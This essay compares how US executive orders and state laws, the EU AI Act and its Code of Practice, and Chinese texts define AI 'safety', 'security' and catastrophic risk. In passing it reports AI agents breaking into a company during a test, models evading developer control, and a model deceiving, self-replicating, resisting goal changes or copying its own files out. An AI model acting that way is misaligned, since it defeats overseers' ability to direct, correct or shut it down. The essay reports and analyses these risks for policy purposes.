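President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, he issued Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Under the new order, AI systems should be free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The administration later renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

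### The plan and the neutrality order of 2025

America's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on a later science program describes the plan as nearly a hundred federal actions to accelerate innovation, build infrastructure and "lead in international diplomacy and security". The word "safety" does not appear in that summary and is uncommon in the plan itself, where it occurs in compounds such as "safety-critical" applications.

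"Security" is much more common and has at least three meanings. Sometimes it means protecting AI systems against theft and tampering. Sometimes it means protecting the country from what the models can do, as when the plan calls for CAISI to evaluate whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks and weapons. In the chapters on exports and diplomacy, it means keeping American technology ahead of China's. The phrase "AI security" in a speech about the plan could therefore have any of these meanings. "Risk" mostly follows the words "national security."

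Yet much of what researchers call AI safety is still in the plan under other names, and the list of severe dangers changed less between 2023 and 2025 than the wording did. The plan recommends research into interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness. Its reason is that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it hard to rely on AI in defense or other uses where lives are at stake. It also proposes screening customers who order synthetic DNA, as Biden's order did.

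The plan did deliberately drop the social harms. It tells NIST to revise its Risk Management Framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). It also criticizes international bodies for vague codes of conduct that promote "cultural agendas" at odds with American values. The administration probably saw several of the joint texts its predecessor had signed in the same way.

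On the same day as the plan, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It applies to large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that federal agencies buy. Vendors must follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admit uncertainty when evidence is incomplete. Under "ideological neutrality", developers should not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can show compliance by disclosing, for example, the standing instructions they give a model. The order allows exceptions for national security systems.

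The order's main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders. It calls DEI an "existential threat to reliable AI", though researchers usually use "existential" for dangers to humanity's survival. The order presents the problem as one of reliability and trust, and does not describe biased answers as unsafe.

Both administrations therefore worried about bias in AI, but about different kinds. Biden's order mainly addressed decisions that disadvantage people because of race, sex or disability, for instance in hiring or housing, while Trump's 2025 order addresses the content of answers. A model that refused to write a joke about one group but wrote one about another might break Trump's order. Software that screened out female job applicants would fall under it only if it was a language model that an agency had bought, and even then the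 order's principles do not really address such screening.

In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which opposes state AI laws. It begins by claiming that American leadership in AI will promote "national and economic security and dominance across many domains". The order asks advisers to draft a federal law that would override state ones, but it exempts state protections for "child safety". Here "safety" has its ordinary meaning. Federal language treats protecting children from a chatbot as a safety matter even when it treats protecting the public from a frontier model as a security matter.

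### Early access and secret benchmarks

A scare over Anthropic's model Mythos prompted the next order. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that a breakthrough by the model led the White House to speed up work on a policy for AI and cybersecurity. Officials wanted federal agencies to be able to use Mythos to search their own networks for flaws, but the same capability would also help attackers.

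Executive Order 14409 was signed on June 2, 2026. The text published in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), never uses the words "safe", "safety" or "harm". It uses "risk" once, in "insider-risk", meaning the danger that an employee leaks something. "Cybersecurity" appears eight times in the body of the order. "Security" appears as a separate word eleven times: eight times in names such as the National Security Agency, twice in the phrase "national security" and once in "AI innovation and security".

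The order sets up a procedure for the most capable models. Several agencies develop classified benchmarks, which are secret standard tests, to measure how good a model is at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government networks, then decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government and the developer choose together. This early release is meant to let partners such as operators of power grids or hospitals repair their systems before the model is widely available.

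All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or approval for new models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft included a request for 90 days of access. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) accurately calls the arrangement an "early look", since the order gives officials no power to stop a release.

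The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. That may understate the role of the Action Plan, which had already called for CAISI to evaluate such models. But the order did shift the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. NIST, CAISI's parent, is among those to be consulted.

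The order also changes what "frontier" means. The House committee quotes guidance from the intelligence services that defines a frontier model as any general-purpose system near the cutting edge on public benchmarks of reasoning, science and overall ability. Under the June order, a "covered frontier model" is one that is good at hacking, so a model could lead the world in biology without being covered.

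The threats described in the order all come from human attackers. It refers to "external threats" and theft by adversaries, and it directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including people who use AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) to obtain data unlawfully. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the order also ties security to wider economic aims, especially protecting American intellectual property. The theft of a model thus counts as a security failure even if the thief's only aim is commercial, such as selling a cheaper chatbot.

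The agencies finalized the testing framework in August but had not published it as of September. The benchmarks are also classified, so outsiders cannot check how much hacking ability the government considers too much. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a published test of hacking skill would help people who want to train models that are better at hacking. But it also means that neither Congress as a whole nor the public can discuss the closest thing to a federal threshold for dangerous AI.

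### "Super intelligence" and the industry accord

Trump's Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to the law firm Wiley's alert, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, the new term applies from now on to letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old one.

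The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, meaning a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Among researchers, "superintelligence" means a still hypothetical intellect far beyond the best human minds, and fear of losing control of it is an important part of the debate over AI safety. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Under the order's definition, such a ban would cover existing software such as spam filters.

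The meaning may still change. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until late November, to draft a legal definition. Wiley's lawyers expect the draft to reflect a speech he gave at the UN Security Council six days before the order. In it, he argued against new international structures that could constrain innovation, and drew attention to American work on model testing, cybersecurity and law enforcement.

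By early December federal usage was mixed. Giella found a State Department page that introduces an initiative as its flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times, and an Energy Department announcement that uses "AI" to describe half of its twelve listed projects. NIST has said it is updating its communications. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed his own order telling state agencies to keep "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would keep it too. For anyone comparing official texts, the renaming means that a search for "AI safety" will miss new federal documents on that subject.

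The second product of September 29 was an agreement that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed after a meeting with the president. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". By Duball's summary, the companies should monitor their models' capabilities and the models' "alignment" with the intended aims. They should give their oversight staff enough power to make sure that models do not hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways. Outside evaluators should assess the companies' controls, and an independent committee of the board should review internal reports on them.

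The danger here is that a model might hack without anyone having asked it to, whereas the June order dealt with criminals or foreign governments using AI to attack. Duball traces the change to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into a company that hosts AI models. The federal government had thus returned to something close to loss of control, which Biden's order had named in 2023, but this time through a voluntary pact with six firms.

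The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". He also said that if people misused the models, the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would "nab them". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President Vance praised the preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), and the administration set up a Super Intelligence Task Force under the director of national intelligence. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he refused to cooperate with China.

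Opinions of the accord depend on what people expected from it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* considers the safeguards sensible but objects that wording such as "believe" and "should" compels nobody, and that companies will keep racing until safety failures cost them more than racing earns them. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord the start of a self-regulation standard and in many ways a positive step. Both could be right if other institutions later adopt the standard. Courts and insurers sometimes treat an industry's own promises as evidence of what a careful company does, and a company that had signed the accord would find it awkward to argue that nobody could have foreseen a model breaking into someone else's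 computers.

### Catastrophe in numbers

The states have gone further in writing definitions into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and centers on the term "catastrophic risk". A risk must meet all of the several conditions in the definition.

The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and it must come from a developer's work on, or release of, a frontier model, which the law defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. (Biden's order had used the same number.) The model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident. And the model must do one of three things in that incident:

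- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The law excludes lawful activities of the federal government, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and information that people could get in similar form from other public sources.

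The single-incident requirement can exclude large harms that build up over many incidents. Suppose a popular model gives wrong advice about drug doses and a thousand people die over a year, each in a separate incident. The toll is twenty times the threshold, but no single incident comes near it, and the model has done none of the three listed things. Under NIST's definition, the model is unsafe because it endangers human life. California deals with some slower harms in other statutes. SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide.

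The numbers in SB 53 define how bad an outcome must be to count as catastrophic, but not how likely it must be, and the engineering definition of risk requires both. The law's standard for likelihood is "foreseeable and material", which has no percentage attached. A one in a million chance of 60 deaths is probably immaterial and a one in ten chance probably isn't, but the law does not specify where between them the line falls. It also does not set a level of catastrophic risk above which a developer must hold a model back. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, set their own thresholds in their published frameworks.

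New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through CBRN weapons or a model's own criminal conduct. It would also have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Engineers would recognize this as a tolerable-risk test, and a court could have decided what risk was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended version, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the ban and largely follows California's terms, including its definition of catastrophic risk. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

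Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. It also takes effect in January 2027. From 2028, it will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, which can reveal whether a developer is ignoring its own safety framework.

State law as a whole has no single idea of AI harm, although these states agree. Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination, and the developer xAI sued over it. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, the federal Justice Department intervened in that lawsuit, and a bipartisan draft in Congress in June 2026 would have temporarily overridden some state AI laws. Duball says most of the recent state bills target chatbots and automated decisions about people, so bills about catastrophe are a minority.

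### The four questions side by side

The American texts fill in the four blanks in the engineering definition of safety as follows.

| Text | What does it protect? | Where does harm come from? | How much risk is tolerable? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework (2023), "safe" | Life, health, property, environment | Any AI system, under defined conditions | Left open | The organization that uses the framework |
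| Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | The same, plus rights, workers, consumers and national security | Misuse, malfunction, loss of control | Left open; reporting above 10^26 operations | Developers, who had to report to the government |
| AI Action Plan (2025) | National security, economic lead, free speech | Adversaries, criminals, poorly understood models | Left open | Federal agencies, with developers |
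| Order 14409 (June 2026) | Computer networks, infrastructure, intellectual property | Attackers who use AI | A classified threshold for early access, with no limit on release | The NSA sets the threshold; developers choose whether to take part |
| Industry accord (September 2026) | Mainly computer systems | Models that act in unintended ways | Left open | Companies, with outside evaluators |
| California SB 53 (in force 2026) | Life, health, property | Frontier models, by three routes | Severity in numbers; probability left open | Large developers, in published frameworks |

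The differences matter most in cases that some of the texts cover and others don't. If a criminal directs a model, step by step, to shut down a hospital chain's computers, the June order addresses the attack directly. The attack probably falls outside California's definition of catastrophic risk, however many patients die, because that definition includes cyberattacks only when they lack meaningful human oversight. If a model breaks into the same computers on its own, the accord applies and California's definition can too, but the June order helps only if the NSA noticed the model's abilities beforehand.

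For biological weapons, by contrast, California covers more than the federal government does. A model that could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, but wrote mediocre code, would clearly pose a catastrophic risk under California's definition. It would not be a covered frontier model under the federal one, and whether anyone in the federal government examined it before release would depend on CAISI and on the developer's willingness to share it.

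## What does "safety" cover in European Union law?

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a general law on AI. The Artificial Intelligence Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies to any company that sells AI systems in the EU, wherever it is based. It contains two ideas of safety. Most of the Act treats an AI system as a product, like a toy or a lift, that its manufacturer must make safe before selling it. A shorter part, which lawmakers added during the negotiations, deals with large-scale dangers from the most capable general-purpose models.

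### A law about products

The EU has regulated many products by the same method since the 1980s. Legislators set general requirements, for instance that a lift must stop if its cable breaks. European standards bodies write technical standards for meeting these requirements, and a manufacturer that follows the standards is legally presumed to comply. For riskier products, an independent testing organization called a notified body checks compliance. The manufacturer then attaches the CE marking, the two letters on the back of most phone chargers, and can sell the product in every member state. National authorities can order dangerous products off the market.

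The AI Act adopts this framework and much of its vocabulary. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an official online copy of part of the Act, defines "risk" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" much as ISO/IEC Guide 51 does. Most duties fall on the "provider", which develops a system and sells it under its own name, and most of them apply before the sale. They depend heavily on the system's "intended purpose", which the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Relying on a stated purpose works for a lift, but less well for a chatbot that people use for homework, legal advice and company.

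The AI Act protects more than people's health and property, the traditional concerns of product-safety law. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter I*, a law firm's copy of the Act's opening articles, includes the purpose clause, which calls for "a high level of protection of health, safety, fundamental rights enshrined in the Charter". The Charter is the EU's bill of rights, and under the clause this protection includes democracy, the rule of law and the environment. The clause also lists improving the EU's internal market and supporting innovation among the Act's purposes.

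The clause therefore treats safety and fundamental rights as separate concerns. Hiring software that rejects women threatens a right, so the EU can regulate it without calling it unsafe. NIST's framework also separates safety from fairness, but it is voluntary for American companies. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, so it barely addresses "security" in the sense most American documents use.

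### High-risk systems, safety components and serious incidents

The heaviest duties in the product half of the Act apply to "high-risk" systems. An AI system can qualify as high-risk through existing EU laws, listed in an annex to the Act, on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. It qualifies if it is one of these products, or a "safety component" of one, and if those laws require an independent body to assess the product.

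A system can also be high-risk because of how it is used. A separate annex lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Apart from critical infrastructure, these areas mostly concern rights. A provider can avoid the high-risk label by documenting that its system poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an estimate, made while the Commission was preparing its proposal, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

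The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the meaning of "safety component" in July 2026. The term now means a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software that detects a person in a lift's doorway qualifies, but software that predicts which floor the lift should wait on does not, unless a fault in it could hurt someone. The Omnibus expressly excludes systems used only for convenience, efficiency and similar aims unrelated to safety. This is the narrowest meaning of safety in the AI Act, and it does not cover rights.

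Rights do count in the definition of a "serious incident". The term covers any incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is enough, far fewer than in California's definition of catastrophic risk, which admittedly serves a different purpose.

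### One medical device on its way to market

Suppose a company wants to sell software that examines brain scans and alerts doctors to possible strokes. EU law treats diagnostic software as a medical device, and the law on medical devices is on the Act's list. The software is itself the product, so nobody has to decide whether it is a safety component. The next step in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) is to establish whether the product needs third-party assessment. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally does, so the stroke detector is high-risk. A simpler device that its maker may certify without a third party would not be high-risk by this route, regardless of how much AI it contained.

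The company must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These cover risk management, training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For the stroke detector, the data requirement would mean checking, among other things, that the software works on older patients and on images from different makes of scanner. Human oversight would mean that a doctor can understand an alert well enough to overrule it.

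The company follows the conformity assessment procedure in medical device law, which also covers the AI requirements, so it does not need separate certificates for medicine and for AI. A notified body that already assesses medical devices may check the AI requirements if it has shown the necessary competence, but it must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. The notified body also examines the company's quality management system, meaning its procedures for keeping products up to standard. The Omnibus requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where product law already gives equal protection, so that manufacturers can skip the duplicate requirement.

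If the assessment succeeds, the company declares that the software conforms, attaches the CE marking and can sell it throughout the EU. The company must then monitor how the software performs in hospitals and report serious incidents. The software needs a new assessment if an update affects its compliance and was not foreseen in the original assessment.

For machinery, lawmakers went further towards treating AI as an ordinary part of a product. The Omnibus takes industrial machines out of most of the AI Act and requires the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law by August 2028. Machinery law would then cover both a robot arm's software and its physical guards.

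### Systemic risk

A general-purpose model does not fit this scheme, because its developer cannot know whether a customer will build it into a stroke detector or a video game. The Act therefore gives developers of such models separate duties, and further ones if their models pose "systemic risk".

A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale, for instance through products that other companies build on the model. Safety is one of five things such a risk might threaten, and the definition lists it separately from public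 security.

Nobody can measure all this before a model exists, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than a set amount of computation. The threshold is 10^25 operations, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. California's threshold is ten times higher. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each word fragment in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion fragments therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is over the European threshold and well under the Californian one.

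A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing one. The Commission notes in its guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. It can change the threshold without a new law.

### The Code of Practice

The Act sets out the extra duties for these models in only a few lines. Providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against attack and theft. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, turned those lines into some forty pages of commitments, the Safety and Security chapter. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess:

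- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, defined as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model"
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior among large populations or powerful decision-makers

The first three closely match the dangers in President Biden's 2023 order. Europe adds manipulation, which Samwald and colleagues link to democratic processes and fundamental rights. They say loss of control may arise from causes such as deception, self-replication or resistance to changes in a model's goals. They also apply the precautionary principle to risks that science cannot yet fully assess, so where evidence about loss of control is weak, signatories should prepare instead of waiting for more.

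An earlier draft caused a dispute over rights. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), which representatives of the Act's co-legislators sent to the commissioner responsible for technology, complained that assessing various risks to rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary". They insisted that these were systemic risks under the Act. The final chapter partly addresses the complaint by requiring signatories to consider a longer list of examples, including discrimination, privacy, public mental health and the environment, when they identify their model's systemic risks. But a company can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination, which it cannot do for the four named risks.

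The chapter also separates safety from security, though not as Lin and colleagues do. Its "safety mitigations" include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, even when users try to get around the refusals. Its "security mitigations" protect the model itself against theft and unauthorized access. The International AI Safety Report uses the terms in largely the same way, and Yoshua Bengio had a leading role in both documents. The "insider threats" that Samwald and colleagues say companies must guard against include disgruntled employees, industrial spies and the AI model itself, which might copy its own files out of the company.

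### Closer to a company framework than to a certificate

Each signatory writes its own safety and security framework, which defines risk tiers by what a model can do and describes the safeguards for each. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. Before release, the company estimates the probability and severity of each risk, adds a safety margin, and decides whether the result is acceptable. If it is not, the company must restrict or withhold the model, or improve the safeguards and assess the model again.

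Leading developers had already adopted frameworks of this kind before the Code existed. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample *Safety and Security Framework* for an imaginary developer. It draws mainly on the Code's third draft and, to a lesser extent, on a study of what company policies have in common. The two sources were similar enough for METR to combine them in one document. By contrast, the policies of OpenAI and Google could not be used to write the conformity file for a stroke detector.

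Unlike under product law, no notified body approves a frontier model, and the model carries no CE marking. Companies must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or an early search finds nobody qualified. They can estimate risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of numbers. The chapter is much more precise about model theft than about catastrophic risk. Companies must defend their models against attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, but the chapter doesn't state what probability of a biological attack would be too high.

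A company framework on its own, however, is not enforced by any regulator. Under EU law, the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the full framework and a detailed report on each model, including why the company considers the risks acceptable. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. Californian regulators have no comparable power over a model whose developer has followed its own published framework.

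Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act are mandatory. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Companies that have not signed must show by other means that they comply with the Act. Signatories get less legal protection than a manufacturer that follows a European standard, because the Code does not create a presumption of conformity.

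### Which duties apply in December 2026

The Omnibus changed the implementation dates as well as the definitions. The dates below are from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as some forms of social scoring; duties on staff training in AI |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
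| August 2, 2026 | Transparency rules, for example on telling people that they are talking to a chatbot; enforcement of the duties above |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |

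General-purpose models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

High-risk uses were due to come under the Act in August 2026. Cuatrecasas, a law firm, calls the delay a "significant postponement" in its summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The EU said it delayed the rules because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. This is a weakness of the product method, since manufacturers can hardly follow unfinished standards. Many older systems will be exempt for even longer. If a company lawfully sells one unit of its stroke detector before August 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

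As a result, the Act's rules on systemic risk are already enforceable, while the main duties in its product half are a year or more away, even though that half is much longer and covers far more companies. A developer in Europe must now assess whether its frontier model could escape human control, but the seller of a hiring tool has no duty yet under the Act to test it for discrimination. Ordinary equality law still applies to employers.

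The newest bans don't fit neatly into either half. A provider may not sell an image generator that foreseeably produces sexual deepfakes of real people unless the generator has "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures". "Safety" here covers people's dignity and privacy as well as their health, even though the same regulation narrows the definition of a safety component by removing convenience features.

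### Can anyone certify a fundamental right?

Critics of the Act object that rights cannot be regulated like machine parts. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius made an early version of this objection in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), warning that private standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights would do much of the real rule-making.

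An engineer can test whether the guard on a press stops a hand, but whether a hiring tool discriminates depends partly on who applies and how the employer uses the scores. A court then considers whether the employer had a legitimate aim and used proportionate means, and laboratory tests cannot settle those questions in advance.

Even the measurable part involves a choice. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants from one group are qualified, and 20 of 100 from another. A tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants in each group for interview, and 80% of those it selects from each group are qualified. However, it also selects 10 of the 50 unqualified applicants in the first group (20%) and only 4 of the 80 in the second (5%), so an unqualified applicant from the first group is four times as likely to get an interview. As long as the tool sometimes selects unqualified people and the groups have different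 shares of qualified applicants, it cannot make all three rates equal across the groups. Whoever writes a standard would have to decide which rates should be equal, which is a question of justice more than of engineering.

Defenders of the Act can reply that courts decide whether rights have been violated, and that the Act does not certify that a system respects them. It requires providers to test their data for bias, keep logs and allow for human oversight, which makes violations easier to find and prove. Public bodies and some companies that use high-risk systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights in their own setting. Equality bodies and similar authorities can demand a provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority. The Omnibus widened the legal basis for using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias, which companies otherwise often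 cannot do lawfully.

The reply is more convincing about evidence than about prevention. Logs and test results would greatly help someone who suspects that a tool rejected her because of her sex. But among the high-risk uses that are not part of a regulated product, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor, so the maker of a hiring tool checks its own work. Users' duty to assess the effects on rights does not start until December 2027.

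### What the two halves leave open

The two halves of the Act differ on the four questions that the engineering definition leaves to lawmakers. The product half protects health, safety and fundamental rights. The rules on systemic risk also protect public security and society as a whole, but count only large-scale harm. The product half covers harm from a particular system that malfunctions, treats people unfairly, or is misused or attacked in foreseeable ways. The rules on systemic risk cover harm from what a model can do when used by anyone, including a terrorist, or when acting on its own.

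The two halves are more alike in how much risk they tolerate. Lawmakers decided that no use of the banned practices is acceptable. For everything else, the remaining risk must be "acceptable", but there is no numerical limit. In both halves, the provider is the first to judge whether the risk is acceptable. A notified body checks that judgment for medical devices and some other products, and national authorities can intervene after the sale. For frontier models, the AI Office reviews the company's reasoning.

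Some harms may fall under neither. If a chatbot's wrong advice about drug doses caused a thousand separate deaths, California's definition of catastrophic risk would not cover them, and it is unclear whether the European rules would, despite the broad purpose clause. The chatbot is not a medical device if its maker did not intend it for medical use. The deaths might not count as a systemic risk either, because a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a much weaker model could give the same bad advice. A provider that follows the Code would have to report a death within ten days of learning that its model was involved. Whether it had a duty to prevent the deaths would depend on how broadly the AI Office and the courts read the word "specific".

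## What does "safety" cover in Chinese documents?

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". A translator who writes "AI safety" when translating a Chinese document has therefore decided which one the drafters meant. The choice matters because officials use *anquan* for very different concerns, including accidents, cyberattacks, political unrest, foreign bans on chip sales and the survival of humanity.

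### How translators choose

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and the neighboring words usually show which is meant. After the words for "network" and "country", it means security. The word appears in the Chinese names of both China's main committee for technical standards on AI safety, officially called National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), and the committee's best-known document on AI, the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 publishes its own English translations, so its drafters choose between the two English words themselves. In the first English version, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), the committee undertakes to "ensure AI safety" but also puts "equal emphasis on development and security".

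Some translators render *anquan* as both "safety" and "security". In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge whose Chinese title contains *anquan* once. The English version uses "AI safety and security", according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language.

*Anquan* is hardest to interpret when it follows "AI" and nothing else narrows its meaning. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Sheehan (2024) translates it as "safety/security" and picks one word only when the context seems clear. His caution is justified, because for years senior leaders called for AI that was "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" in contexts that suggested they meant national security and China's own control over the technology. China's first rules on recommendation algorithms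 and deepfakes required "safety/security evaluations" meant to stop politically sensitive content and protect citizens' economic and social rights.

Policy advisers also often repeat a Communist Party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." In this sense of *anquan*, catching up with the United States in AI would make China safer. Someone who worries about losing control of advanced models would probably say it would make China less safe.

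### The Third Plenum clause

In July 2024 the Party published the decision of its Third Plenum, a meeting held about every five years at which top leaders set economic and social policy. The official English translation calls on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates the phrase more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." The official translation adds the goal of safe AI, while the literal one mentions only a system of supervision and regulation. Neither translation specifies what the system should guard against.

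Sheehan interprets the clause by its position in the document. It appears in a long section on national security, in a subsection on "public security governance" that covers emergency response and disaster prevention and relief. The subsection mentions food and drug safety, early warning of biological dangers, cybersecurity and AI, in that order. A different section briefly mentions content written by generative AI. Sheehan infers that the leaders had in mind large-scale threats to the public, similar to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics. He is confident that they did not mean politically sensitive content.

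The argument about content is stronger than the comparison with disasters, because the drafters had no need to cover the same subject twice. Food and drug safety mostly consists of routine inspection, so the Party may equally have wanted regulators to treat AI like any other product that can hurt people. And since cybersecurity comes immediately before AI, the clause may be as much about hackers as about accidents.

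Official commentary didn't settle the matter. An explainer published with the decision mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but not catastrophic risks. An article in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, came closer to Western discussions of AI safety by calling for "frontier safety technology" and for large general-purpose models that people can control. Sheehan himself calls the picture mixed.

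### The framework of 2024 and 2025

TC260 has been much more specific. The committee works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI. It has published a new version of its framework every September since 2024.

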